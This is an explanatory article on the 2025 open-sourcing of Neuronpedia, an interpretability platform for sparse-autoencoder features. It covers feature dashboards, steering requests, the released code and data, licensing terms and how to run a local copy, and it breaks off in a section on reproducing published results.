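# The open-sourcing of Neuronpedia in 2025

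## What Neuronpedia is and why its code was released

Neuronpedia is a public website for looking inside language models, the programs that generate text in products such as ChatGPT. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in 2023, and the nonprofit Decode Research runs it. Its users work on interpretability, research into what happens inside an AI model as it turns input into output. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the site offers a database of material from inside models and free tools for testing ideas about how they work, and visitors can use the tools without their own graphics processor.

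On 31 March 2025 the project released more than four terabytes of data and the code of the whole platform as open source, so that anyone may run, change and share the code. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) wrote that the project aims to speed up the understanding of AI models, so that people have a better chance of aligning them (making them act in line with human interests) by the time they become very powerful. His reasons for opening the code were more practical and had a lot to do with the team's small size.

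### A feature page

A single page, such as the one for a feature about cats in GPT-2 Small, shows most of what the platform does. GPT-2 Small is an early OpenAI model that researchers like because it is small and takes little computing power to study. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then add to those numbers in turn. An activation is the number that one unit inside the model, such as a neuron, takes on a given piece of text. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) describe the researcher's problem as finding out how and where a model encodes particular concepts in its activations. Studying single neurons doesn't work well for this because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

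A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to get around this. It rewrites the model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. If x is the list of 768 numbers at one point in the model, the SAE computes each feature's activation as f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i), where w_i and b_i are values fixed in training. It then rebuilds x as approximately f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … plus a constant, where d_i is the direction of feature i, also a list of 768 numbers. Training rewards an accurate copy of x and penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers hope that, with few features active at once, each will stand for one recognisable thing.

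Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, trained the SAE that contains the cat feature. Neuronpedia calls a set of features at one layer a source. This source is named 10-res-jb, for layer 10, the residual stream (the running list of numbers that the layers add to), and Bloom's initials. It has 24,576 features, 32 for every number in the list, and the cat feature is number 16899.

Each feature has a page called a dashboard, which normally shows the texts on which the feature activates most strongly, along with statistics and an explanation. Neuronpedia computed this dashboard from 24,576 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long, and gives the feature's density as 0.025%, which means that it activates on about one token in 4,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the explanation "mentions of cats or similar words related to cats", and GPT-4o mini wrote "references to cats or cat-related themes".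 In this method, called autointerp, someone gives a language model the texts that activate the feature most strongly and asks what the feature is about. Some explanations also have a score of up to 100, according to Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, *SAE Features*. A language model uses the explanation to predict how strongly the feature should activate on known texts, and the score reflects how well the predictions match the actual activations.

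The explanations leave out the feature's effect on what the model writes next. The dashboard lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely, and for the cat feature these include "aclysm", "heter", "apult", "alogue", "alyst", "hedral" and "fish". With "cat" in front, they become cataclysm, catheter, catapult, catalogue, catalyst, cathedral and catfish. The feature may well activate on the animal and still make these endings more likely, since "cat" can be a whole word or the start of a longer one. It may also respond to the letters "cat" in any word. A visitor can check by typing "kitten" or "catalogue" into the page and watching the activation.

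Different models can also explain the same feature differently. For feature 404 in the same source, Neuronpedia has an explanation from GPT-3.5 Turbo about public figures making statements on social media, and one from GPT-4o mini about the phrase "took to" followed by a platform. The feature promotes tokens such as Twitter, Facebook and Instagram, which fit either explanation. An autointerp explanation is best treated as a tentative description that somebody still has to check.

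Besides inspecting features, users can steer a model, which means changing its output by adding a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activations x while the model runs. The result is x + αd, where α sets the strength. Neuronpedia's home page uses a cat feature as its example. Steering and live tests both need an inference server, a program that holds the model in memory and computes activations or steered text on request. Neuronpedia differs from an archive of files largely because it runs these servers, which cost money every month.

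### From a game to a research service

The site began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 Small's neurons, before it had any SAE features. Lin built it with data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team and informal advice from William Saunders, and added data from Neuroscope, an earlier catalogue by the researcher Neel Nanda. GPT-4 had already written explanations for the neurons, but Lin thought they were not very good, so he turned the task of improving them into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. He hoped to use the results to train models that could explain neurons accurately. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. However, the scoring method often ignored context, so a higher score did not always mean a better explanation. For example, if a neuron responded to "cat" only after a colour,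 the explanation "the word 'cat'" could outscore a more exact one.

Neuronpedia was short of money throughout. Much of this history is recorded in *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, its fundraising page on Manifund, a site that directs donations to charitable projects. Austin Chen of Manifund made the first grant, $2,500, in 2023. He admired the website but was unsure whether the game would ever be useful for AI safety. By 9 February 2024 the funding had all run out and Lin was paying the bills himself. He was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the coding, design, operations and grant-writing. He asked for $250,000 to cover a year, and listed a lack of resources to keep the service running among the ways the project might fail.

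By then the project had changed direction. Lin and Bloom had uploaded Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small, which produced about 295,000 dashboards, and Lin had come to think that the game served only one part of one research question. In early 2024, under Bloom's direction, he closed the game and refocused the site on serving researchers. In March 2024 the site gained an API, which lets other programs request data and run the site's functions. The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on risks to humanity's long-run future, then agreed to support the project.

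Shortly before the release, Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) named Decode Research as the site's builder and operator, Lin as its primary contributor, and Ashgro Inc. as its fiscal sponsor, meaning a charity that receives and administers donations on a project's behalf. The site had no advertising and no plans to earn money, so it relied on grants. Lin's announcement thanks three funders: the Long-Term Future Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Only the Survival and Flourishing Fund has a published amount from close to the release. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommended $133,000 for Decode, funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn, with Ashgro as the receiving charity. Lin also thanks OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose Fast Grants programme gave money too, according to Manifund's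 *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*.

Both the staff and the funders have changed since. Bloom, who cofounded Decode, has left and now runs model transparency work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. David Chanin develops SAELens, Decode's library for training and using SAEs, which Bloom originally wrote. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes SAELens and Neuronpedia as the same organisation. In autumn 2026 Neuronpedia's home page listed Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and Manifund as supporters alongside the Long-Term Future Fund and AISTOF, without giving amounts. Anthropic's researchers also supply several of the methods that the site now features.

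### The decision to open the code

The team decided to open-source Neuronpedia about two months before the announcement, so around the end of January 2025. Lin writes that the longer-term benefits of open code had come to outweigh the short-term priority of adding features quickly. The team paused most major changes while it refactored the code (reorganised it without changing what it does), cleaned it up and wrote documentation.

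The code was not released earlier because preparing it took a lot of work. Neuronpedia consists of a website, a database, several server programs and the cloud machines that run them, and Lin mentions security, backward compatibility and extensibility among the issues to settle before outsiders could use them. The database was a particular obstacle because its schema, which defines the tables and what each one holds, was changing significantly from week to week. A team that runs the only copy can change the schema and convert its own data at once, but when other people run copies too, each change can break theirs.

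Lin lists what people will get from the release, and one item describes a problem the team itself had. Each collaboration with a research group added something that every visitor could use afterwards. Work on AxBench, a Stanford benchmark of steering methods, let visitors explore and search "concepts" as an alternative to SAE features. But the team had to spend time on engineering for every such project, talking with the researchers and verifying that the implementation was right. Lin writes that collaborations "don't scale". An earlier request for computing funds, Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, gives an idea of the workload. In it, a team of three, Bloom, Curt Tigges and Lin, planned 40 million dashboards for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs.

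With the code open, researchers could write the technical parts of their own projects, and the team could build the interface and handle scaling where needed. The result could then be merged into neuronpedia.org, which would make it available to everyone. A diagram on Decode's fundraising page shows researchers, startups and labs copying the platform and contributing their improvements back. Lin also expected AI coding agents to make contributing easier, and the team added files to the code that give these agents the context they need.

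Releasing the code also benefits people who may never contribute to it. Someone who has trained SAEs on a particular dataset can self-host the platform, running a copy on their own computer or cloud account. This gives them dashboards, search, steering and an API for their own data. They can also keep the copy private, which matters to anyone whose model or results are not yet public, because the shared site is of little use to them. Lin also describes a way to export activations and explanations to a public store, from which other people can load them into their own copies, though he marked this as still in progress.

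People can also fork the platform, which means copying the code and changing it independently, or take only the parts they want. A group with its own system for running models could keep Neuronpedia's website and replace the inference server, as long as the new server accepts and returns data in the published format. The team demonstrated this kind of reuse by giving the coding agent Claude Code a single prompt, from which it built a small steering app called "Steerify" out of Neuronpedia's components with no further help. The team also adapted the steering page into a prototype for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour from a model. The people who ran both trials know the code best, so the trials are weak evidence of how a newcomer would manage.

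Lin does not claim that the release makes published results reproducible or that open code would let the platform outlive its makers, though people often expect both benefits from open research software. The exchange of data comes close to the first, but he presents it as a way for others to load somebody's work and tinker with it, which is a looser aim than checking whether a finding holds. Nothing in the announcement suggests that he was thinking about the platform's durability, although he had been paying for the servers himself a year earlier. Either benefit may still follow from the release, but the team did not promise it.

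### What would stay the same, and the main risk

Lin expected the team's work to stay mostly the same. The team would keep adding support for the newest interpretability methods, and it had a long list of features that had been waiting since the two-month pause. The only difference would be that it would handle significant changes more carefully, especially those to the database schema, and document them better to help people running other copies.

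The team would also continue working directly with researchers, and Lin expected it to do most of the work in those collaborations in the near term. This somewhat weakens the main practical argument for the release, which was that open code would relieve a small team of engineering work. At first, the team had more to do, because it had to write documentation and take other people's copies into account while continuing the old collaborations. Any relief depended on outsiders learning the code well enough to change it.

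Lin said the biggest risk was that the code was too poorly documented or structured for other people to use. He released it anyway because he wanted people to start experimenting as soon as possible, and he admitted that extending the platform was still hard for anyone who did not know the code intimately. His near-term plans included tutorials on loading one's own SAEs, sample contributions, automatic retries when data processing fails, a clearer place in the code for adding a new visualisation, and tests for all of the services. The missing tests were probably the most serious gap for outside contributors, because without them a newcomer has no easy way to tell whether a change has broken something elsewhere.

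## What was released and on what terms

The release consists of code and data. All of the code is in one repository on GitHub, a folder of files with a record of every change. The repository took up about 24 MB in April 2026. The data is more than 100,000 times larger, and the team keeps it in a separate public store on Amazon's cloud. The code has a standard open-source licence, but the terms for the data are harder to establish.

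### The services

Visitors to neuronpedia.org interact directly only with the webapp, which produces the site's pages and answers API requests. The team wrote it in TypeScript using Next.js, a framework for making websites. TypeScript makes up 73% of the code in an early fork of Neuronpedia, and Python, which the model servers use, makes up 24%.

A Postgres database stores the features, activations and explanations, along with user accounts and user-made lists of features. The webapp fills in most of a dashboard from this database, so people can browse a model's features when the model isn't running. Only live tests and steering require a running model.

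The inference server uses the Python library PyTorch to run the model and its SAEs. It can steer the model, test single features live, and find the features that respond most strongly to a new text. Each model needs its own instance of the server. The database can hold many more models than the team can afford to keep running, and the public site offers steering only for models that have a server.

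The autointerp server uses Delphi, an open-source library from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, to generate and score explanations of features.

The repository also contains utility scripts that people run by hand for large jobs such as explaining thousands of features or exporting data. One script converts new dashboards into Neuronpedia's format, but a separate program, SAEDashboard, has to compute them first. With the example settings, this uses about 3.1 million tokens of text, as much as the cat feature's dashboard, and takes between half an hour and a few hours for one SAE. Someone who wants to add their own SAE therefore needs SAEDashboard and SAELens as well as the Neuronpedia repository.

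The team later added a graph server, which generates attribution graphs. These are diagrams of how features inside a model combine to produce its next token. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) announced the feature that June. The early fork has no such server. According to the server's guide, Neuronpedia sends finished graphs straight to cloud storage because a single file can exceed 100 MB.

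### How a steering request works

When a visitor wants GPT-2 Small to continue a sentence with the cat feature turned up, the visitor's browser, or a program using the API, first sends the webapp a message. Neuronpedia's guide *Steering* specifies that the message contains the prompt, the name of the model and a list of features to steer. For the cat feature, the list gives the source 10-res-jb, the number 16899 and a strength. The remaining fields are settings, such as how many tokens to write and how random the choice of each token should be. Another setting, the seed, is a number that makes the random choices repeatable.

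The webapp passes the request to the inference server that holds GPT-2 Small, along with a secret key that lets the server reject requests from anyone else. The server splits the prompt into tokens and starts running the model. When the calculation reaches the point where the SAE was trained, the server adds αd, a multiple of the cat feature's direction. α is the feature's strength times a multiplier that applies to every feature in the request. In the guide's example, for one of Google's Gemma 2 models, the strength is 38.5 and the multiplier is 4, so α is 154.

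The SAEs in this set work on the residual stream just before it enters a layer, as the configuration on one of Neuronpedia's GPT-2 dashboards shows for layer 1. GPT-2 Small's twelve layers are numbered 0 to 11, so steering with a feature from 10-res-jb leaves the first ten layers' work on the prompt unchanged and alters only what layers 10 and 11 process. The model then chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats until it reaches the limit.

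Neuronpedia now offers two other ways to steer. The first multiplies the component of the activations along d by the strength and leaves the rest unchanged. A strength of 0 therefore removes that direction from the activations, whereas in the standard method it does nothing. The second caps how far the activations can go along d and changes them only when they would exceed the cap.

The model also writes a continuation without steering, and the webapp returns both texts for comparison. A single pair is weak evidence of what a feature does, since an ordinary continuation can change a lot from one seed to the next. The webapp saves the result in the database so that Neuronpedia can show the same text when the visitor reloads the page or shares the link. Generating it again on a graphics processor would add about ten seconds or more.

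### Replacing one service and keeping the rest

The webapp and the inference server are separate programs written in different languages, so the messages between them need an exact format. Neuronpedia defines this format in schemas that follow OpenAPI, a standard for describing in a machine-readable file which requests a server accepts, what fields each request has and what the server returns. For example, a steering request must have its prompt in one named field and its features in another.

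Neuronpedia's *Inference Server* lists the twelve kinds of request that the inference server's schema now describes. Seven measure activations, two steer the model, and the others split text into tokens, fetch a feature's direction, and find features with similar directions. A generator turns the schema into TypeScript and Python code for sending these requests. To change a message, developers edit the schema, regenerate this code, and then change the server and the webapp. This makes a mismatch easier to find if they forget to update one side.

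The schemas also make it possible to swap in a different inference server, as Lin suggested. If the new server follows the schema, the dashboards, search pages and steering page need no changes. A laboratory can instead keep its own server's format and rewrite the part of the webapp that makes the requests, which is all in one folder. The team has since switched to a newer program, interp-engine, to run the models on Neuronpedia.

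OpenAPI doesn't officially support streaming, in which a server sends text piece by piece as the model writes it. The team has tried to define a schema for streaming anyway, but a replacement server may need extra work to support it. The schemas specify the format of each message but not how a server should interpret the values in it. If one server rescales every feature's direction to the same length and another doesn't, a strength of 40 will have different effects on the two, even though both follow the schema. Comparing a replacement inference server's results with the original's on a few known features could reveal such differences.

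The OpenAPI files describe requests to the servers that run models, so they don't protect against changes to the database's tables, which were one of the team's main worries before the release.

### The data

Lin's announcement describes the data as all of Neuronpedia's public data at the time. It covered 11 models and came to more than 4 terabytes, with over 60 million features, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations.

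These figures are rounded minimums, so averages based on them are rough. Four terabytes across 60 million features is about 67 kB per feature, and 3 billion activations is 50 per feature. That works out to about 1.3 kB per activation, far too much for a single number, so each "activation" is probably a whole passage of text with a value for each token, like the passages shown on a dashboard.

If so, the exports contain only some of the evidence about each feature. The cat feature, with a density of 0.025%, is active on roughly 790 of the 3.1 million tokens behind its dashboard, and fifty passages are unlikely to include them all. The exports are therefore good for finding a feature's strongest examples or for studying explanations in bulk. A researcher would usually have to run the model again to find out how a feature behaves when it is only weakly active.

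There are also about 10 million fewer explanations than features, so at least that many features have no explanation. The true number is probably higher, since some features, including the cat feature, have two explanations.

Before the release, people could get the same kind of data, but less conveniently. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports*, an older guide, offers full downloads for some SAEs and says the team was gradually exporting the others. Researchers could email to request a particular export, which the team could usually supply within 48 hours. The API gave access to everything, but fetching a source like 10-res-jb one feature at a time would take 24,576 requests, and the team wanted to avoid overloading its server. After the release, people no longer had to ask for exports, and they also had the software that reads the files, so they could load the data into a working copy of the site.

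By late November 2026, the collection had grown to 43 models and more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata, according to Neuronpedia's home page. The number of models had almost quadrupled, but the stated volume had risen by only about a quarter, so the newer models probably have much less data each. Those figures cover what visitors can browse, which may not exactly match what they can download. The site still has an exports page, and its documentation still offers the data for download.

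Adding data to the public store is harder than downloading it. In April 2026, people who had made their own dashboards could load the data into their own copy of the platform, but they still had to contact the Neuronpedia team to have it uploaded to the public store and made available to every other copy.

### The MIT licence

The repository has the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change, publish and sell the software for any purpose without paying a fee. The main condition is that anyone who passes on the software, or a substantial part of it, must include the copyright notice and the licence text. The software comes without any warranty, and the licence excludes liability for damage, so a researcher who gets wrong activations because of a bug has no claim against Decode.

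People who change the code don't have to share their changes. A company could fork Neuronpedia, add features, and sell access to the result without publishing its own code. Some other licences, such as the GNU Affero General Public License, require anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to offer its users the modified code.

Lin wanted improvements to return to the public site, and a stricter licence might have brought some back by requiring users to share them. However, it would also have discouraged laboratories and startups that need to keep their work private, and the team wanted them to use the platform too. Under the MIT licence, contributions depend on goodwill and convenience. Contributing can be more convenient because a group that keeps its changes private has to adapt them to each new version of Neuronpedia.

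The data's licence is less clear. A diagram label on the fundraising page *Decode* describes both the code and the data as "MIT-licensed". But Lin's announcement, the repository's README (its introductory guide) and the site's terms of use contain no licence text for the data. The MIT licence in the repository applies to "software and associated documentation files", and the data exports are stored elsewhere. People can apply the MIT licence to data, but they need to state which files it covers and who is granting the rights.

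The label is good evidence that Decode wants others to reuse the data, and most researchers will probably be comfortable relying on it. Anyone who plans to republish the data or build a product on it has more reason to check the download for a licence file or ask Decode for written terms.

### Rights that Decode cannot grant

A licence can only grant rights that the licensor holds. Much of what Neuronpedia works with belongs to other people, and a perfectly clear licence for the data would not change that.

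The repository doesn't contain the models, so the inference server has to get them elsewhere, usually from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. To run the graph server with Gemma-2-2B, users need a Hugging Face account that already has access to that model. Google's terms for Gemma 2 prohibit certain uses, and anyone who passes the model on must pass on the same restrictions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies to get separate permission if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Neuronpedia's MIT licence doesn't remove any of these conditions. It is less clear whether they also apply to activations recorded from a model, and the answer may differ between models.

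Many of the SAEs also come from outside Decode. Google DeepMind trained those used in the Gemma Scope dashboards, and OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, trained those used in the Llama Scope pages. Each dashboard names the files its SAE came from. Users who want to steer with these features need the SAE itself, and whoever trained it sets the terms for its use. This affects much of the collection, since the team had planned 40 million dashboards for Gemma Scope alone.

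The site's users wrote some of the explanations. In its terms of use, Neuronpedia told contributors that it might export their explanations for researchers to analyse, without personal details such as email addresses, but did not ask them to release the explanations under the MIT licence. Most explanations are a few words long and may be too short for copyright to protect, so the practical risk is small.

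The text on the dashboards is a bigger problem. The passages for Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs come from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and those for Llama Scope come from SlimPajama, a large text collection. The Gemma Scope dashboards use a version of the Pile called "pile-uncopyrighted", a name that suggests its compiler tried to remove copyrighted works. The people who wrote the original web pages generally hold the copyright in them, and Decode cannot license their words.

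A short excerpt on a single dashboard may be legal without permission, as a quotation or as fair use under American law. An export raises the copyright question on a larger scale, because the files for one source could contain most of the sampled text. The source 10-res-jb, for example, has exactly as many features as there are passages behind its dashboards, so with about 50 passages per feature, each passage would appear about 50 times on average. People who only study the data privately have little reason to worry about this, but anyone who republishes it would also be republishing those texts.

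## How to run a copy

People can use Neuronpedia through the public site or its API, run the webapp on their own computer with data from the public store, or add an inference server and an autointerp server to that local copy. The setup instructions are in the repository's README, and ecosyste.ms' *hijohnnylin/neuronpedia*, a page in a catalogue of open-source projects, has the README text from mid-April 2026.

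### Choosing a setup

The public site suits most people who want to look up features, steer a model occasionally, or fetch data for an analysis. It needs only a browser, and it offers some models too large for an ordinary computer. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, has about 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), which take up around 140 GB at two bytes each. A researcher who has found a single steering direction doesn't need a local copy either, because the public site accepts it as a custom vector and gives it a dashboard like a feature's. Uploading a vector from a program requires a free API key, according to the guide to Neuronpedia's Python library.

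The main limit on the Neuronpedia site is 240 steering requests per hour, so steering once with each of the 24,576 features in 10-res-jb would take more than four days. Users also send their prompts to somebody else's server, which saves the results, so they can't use the site for some confidential work.

A local webapp with imported data suits people who want to study a few sources closely, query the database directly or change the site itself. The team recommends at least 16 GB of memory. This setup doesn't run a model, so it doesn't need a graphics processor (GPU), but live tests and steering don't work. The team wrote and tested the instructions on macOS 15, so users of Windows or Linux may have to adapt some commands.

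The full setup is for people who want to steer or test many features, or to change how the servers work. The hardware it needs depends on the model. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters, or 0.5 GB at four bytes each, and the twelve SAEs in Bloom's set add roughly 1.8 GB. Together they fit easily in 16 GB of memory, and the server can run them without a GPU. Another ready-made configuration is for an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, which would fill 16 GB by itself even at two bytes per parameter. Models of that size need a GPU with plenty of memory.

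### Running GPT-2 Small locally

The cat feature from 10-res-jb makes a good first test because the public site has a page to compare it with. The setup relies on Docker, which runs each service in a container with the software it needs, and on make, which turns short commands into longer ones. After downloading the repository, the user builds the webapp and starts it:

```
make webapp-localhost-build
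make webapp-localhost-run
```

The site then appears in the browser at `localhost:3000`. It has the same pages as neuronpedia.org but no features, because the database starts empty. To fill it, the user opens the admin panel at `localhost:3000/admin`, scrolls to gpt2-small, expands res-jb and clicks "Download" next to 10-res-jb. This can take up to an hour, depending on the connection and the processor. The cat feature should then have a page at `localhost:3000/gpt2-small/10-res-jb/16899`. The team recommends importing one source first because it makes mistakes easier to spot.

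The inference server comes next. It requires Poetry, a tool that installs Python libraries. On a computer without an Nvidia GPU, the commands are:

```
make inference-localhost-install
make inference-localhost-build
make inference-localhost-dev MODEL_SOURCESET=gpt2-small.res-jb
```

Users with an Nvidia GPU add `-gpu` to the names of the second and third commands. The last command also names a configuration file, which makes the server load GPT-2 Small and the res-jb set. The name has no layer number because the set covers every layer. People who already have the model from Hugging Face can add `USE_LOCAL_HF_CACHE=1` to the build and start commands to avoid downloading it again. The first start is the slowest. The server is ready when it prints "Initialized: True", and the webapp's test box and steering page should then work for this set.

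### Comparing the copy with the public site

The user can catch obvious errors by glancing at the two cat pages. For a closer comparison, the user can put `/api/feature/` before the model's name in each address, which returns the page's data as structured text. The passages with the strongest activations, the density and the promoted tokens should match, unless Neuronpedia has recomputed the dashboard since the export.

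The explanations may differ simply because visitors can add new ones to the public site at any time. Feature 2371 in 11-res-jb, for example, has three explanations on Neuronpedia. GPT-3.5 Turbo's is about disasters, GPT-4o mini's is about the word "cat" and its variations, and a user uploaded one about words that contain "cat" or relate to cats. An export made before that upload would have only the first two.

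Matching pages show that the import worked, but they don't test the inference server, because both pages display stored results. A better test is to paste a whole passage from the dashboard into the local test box and compare the new activations with the stored ones. The passage should be whole because a feature's activation on a token depends on the text before it. Small differences are normal, but large ones suggest that the server has loaded the wrong SAE or is reading the wrong layer.

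To compare steering, the user can send a request to `/api/steer` on both sites with the same prompt, strength, multiplier and seed, as long as the public site has a server running for GPT-2 Small. The temperature should be 0, so that the model always chooses the most likely token. Comparing the unsteered texts first helps, because any difference between them can't come from the cat feature.

Even a correct copy may not reproduce the public site's text word for word. The public site now runs its models on interp-engine, which Lin (2026) presented in August in *Introducing*, and a copy that runs on different software can round the same calculation slightly differently. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks and all the text that follows. A copy whose output matches the site's for thirty tokens and then differs is therefore much less worrying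 than one whose output differs from the first word.

### Adding one's own SAE

Adding a new SAE takes longer because somebody has to compute its dashboards first. The README uses Chanin's SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B model as its example.

The user first uploads the SAE to Hugging Face in a format that SAELens can read, then downloads SAELens and adds an entry to `pretrained_saes.yaml`, its list of known SAEs. The entry gives the model, the location of the files, the point in the model where the SAE works, and the name the source will have on Neuronpedia. Under the naming pattern in Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder*, Chanin's SAE for layer 12 would be 12-matryoshka-res-dc. The point in the model needs care because Chanin's SAE reads the residual stream just after layer 12 (`hook_resid_post`), while Bloom's SAEs read it just before a layer (`hook_resid_pre`).

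Next, the user downloads SAEDashboard and replaces its normal copy of SAELens, which doesn't have the new entry, with the edited one. They also delete any cached activations from earlier runs. The command that computes the dashboards takes the set's ID, the SAE's ID and the Neuronpedia name, and all three must match the entry in the list.

The example settings use 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or 3,145,728 tokens in all, the same amount of text as the cat feature's dashboard. The team suggests taking the prompts from the model's training data. The program runs 128 prompts at a time, so it needs 192 batches. Each SAE takes at least 30 minutes, so covering all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B with one SAE per layer would take at least 13 hours on one machine.

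The sample is large enough for most features but small for very rare ones. A feature that activates on one token in a million would appear about three times, which is too few to say much about it. The user can raise the number of prompts, but the run will take longer.

The user then runs a script in the Neuronpedia repository and answers a series of prompts, and the script converts the results into Neuronpedia's format. The files and the database they are meant for are both on the user's computer at this point, but the README's next step is to email Lin and have the team upload the files to Decode's public store. After the upload, the user imports them through the admin panel, as with 10-res-jb.

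### Can private data stay private?

Anyone who follows the README has to publish the data first and wait for somebody at Decode to upload it. This fits poorly with Lin's promise in the announcement that people could host their own data and keep their copy private.

The promise still holds for people who can program. The code is open, and the user controls the database, which is ordinary Postgres. A developer could write the converted files straight into it, or change the admin panel to download from a private store, without Decode's permission. But in April 2026 the README had no instructions for this. Its section on custom data was still labeled "under construction", with a note that the team wanted to simplify generating and uploading data. A year earlier, Lin had listed tutorials on loading one's own SAEs among his immediate goals.

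Steering with a private SAE raises a similar problem. The inference server finds SAEs through SAELens's list, and instructions for loading others were still on the team's to-do list. A user would probably have to give the inference server the edited copy of SAELens too, but the README covers that step only for SAEDashboard. TransformerLens, the library behind the server, must also support the model. A workaround lets users swap in the weights of a fine-tuned version of a supported model, but a laboratory with its own unusual model design would have more work to do.

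People who only want to look at their features don't need Neuronpedia. SAEDashboard can save dashboards as an HTML file that opens in any browser, and *SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024) gives a short program that does this for 256 features of a GPT-2 Small SAE. The file has no steering or API, but nothing leaves the user's computer. The guide describes the part of SAEDashboard that prepares data for Neuronpedia as "currently only used internally", which may explain why outsiders get so little help with it.

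Researchers who want their SAEs on the public site may find it easier to use the form in Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs*. Neuronpedia says the form takes less than five minutes and promises a reply within 72 hours, although the team calls the process "somewhat manual".

### Problems a new user is likely to meet

An incomplete import is probably the most serious problem, because it can go unnoticed. The admin panel doesn't check whether all the data arrived, and a source missing a third of its features may look fine to someone who opens a few pages. For 10-res-jb, the user can check that the database contains 24,576 features. Some activations or explanations could still be missing, so it also helps to open pages from different parts of the range. The admin panel can't resume an interrupted import, so the only remedy is to click "re-sync", which downloads the whole source again.

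If steering and live tests fail on a new copy, it is usually because no inference server is running. The README has a warning about this, but the warning's link to the instructions is empty. The instructions are in a later section on running inference.

A local copy supports only one inference server at a time, because few computers could hold several models in memory. The user can still browse features from other models, but to steer another model, they have to stop the server and restart it with a different configuration. The configuration accepts a list of SAE sets, so someone comparing two sets for the same model can load both if there is enough memory.

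One of the autointerp server's scoring methods, EleutherAI's embedding scorer, works only with CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs. It doesn't run on a Mac's graphics chip or on an ordinary processor, so Mac users can follow all the instructions, which the team tested on macOS, and still be unable to use this scorer.

By default, developers have to restart the inference and autointerp servers before code changes take effect. The team left automatic reloading off because the inference server has to load the model and all its SAEs again each time. Adding `AUTORELOAD=1` to the start command turns automatic reloading on. The webapp's development version reloads whenever a file changes, and people who only want to redesign pages can ignore the model servers.

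### Why explanation search needs OpenAI

Without an OpenAI API key, a copy returns no results when you search the explanations, even for a word that appears in hundreds of them. This is easy to mistake for a failed import.

The search matches text by meaning, so a search for "cat" can also find explanations with "feline" or "tabby". It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Neuronpedia gets them from OpenAI's model text-embedding-3-large, with 256 numbers per text. The usual way to compare a query's embedding q with an explanation's embedding e is cosine similarity, q · e / (|q| |e|), which is close to 1 when q and e point in nearly the same direction.

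The comparison works only if the same model produced both lists. Each embedding model arranges meanings in its own way, so one model's numbers for "cat" can't be usefully compared with another model's numbers for "feline". Neuronpedia has used OpenAI's model for the stored explanations, so every new query has to go through that model too. OpenAI offers it only as a paid online service, so nobody can run it locally.

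When someone with a key runs a search, the text goes to OpenAI, even if their copy is otherwise private. If OpenAI withdrew the model, explanation search would stop working on every copy and on the public site until someone replaced the embeddings.

A developer could replace the embeddings by choosing an open embedding model, computing new embeddings for all the stored explanations and changing the search code to match. For one source, this means embedding tens of thousands of short phrases, which a laptop could handle. The full collection has more than 50 million explanations, and their embeddings would take up about 51 GB at four bytes per number.

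The inference server's own search, which finds the features that respond most strongly to a text, doesn't need an OpenAI key. With 10-res-jb loaded, you could try to find the cat feature by searching with a sentence about a cat.

### The Vercel button and the demo servers

In March 2025, newcomers had two quicker ways to start. Lin's announcement had a button for deploying a custom Neuronpedia on Vercel, a web hosting company, which he wrote took only a few clicks. The team also ran a public demo environment with a database and inference servers. People could connect their own copies to it, so they could try out changes to the site without importing data or running a model.

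Both were gone from the README by 4 March 2026, the date of the copy in *hijohnnylin/neuronpedia* (2026) by 每日信息看板, a Chinese-language digest of new projects. They were still missing in April, when the instructions began with setting up a local database. The button remains on the announcement page, but it would be safer to ask the team before relying on it or on the demo servers. The demo may have disappeared because keeping a database and GPUs running for strangers costs money.

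People can still run a copy in the cloud, including on Vercel, but they have to set it up themselves. According to the README, Neuronpedia can run on any cloud, and each of its services has a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building its container. Vercel could host only the webapp. The database and the inference server would have to run elsewhere, and the inference server is the expensive part.

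The guides to the individual services would help with this, but the team still describes them as drafts in the copy on ecosyste.ms. The section on explaining features in bulk only points to Delphi and a script. The repository overview lists three services and leaves out the graph server, although the same README has instructions for running it. A newcomer can get GPT-2 Small working from the README alone, but for most other projects they will probably have to read the code or ask the team for help.

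## What the release does for repeating results and for the platform's survival

A reader who wants to repeat a paper's work on a Neuronpedia feature might look up the paper's data, regenerate it by running the model again, or check whether the paper's interpretation of the feature is correct. The release makes the data easy to look up and often possible to regenerate. It helps much less with checking the interpretation, because two people can agree on every number and both be wrong about what the feature means.

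### Looking up a feature

If a paper cites a feature by its address, such as `gemma-2-2b/20-gemmascope-res-16k/15383`, anyone can open that page on neuronpedia.org or on a copy of the site that has the source. The live page can change, but an export keeps the data as it was when downloaded.

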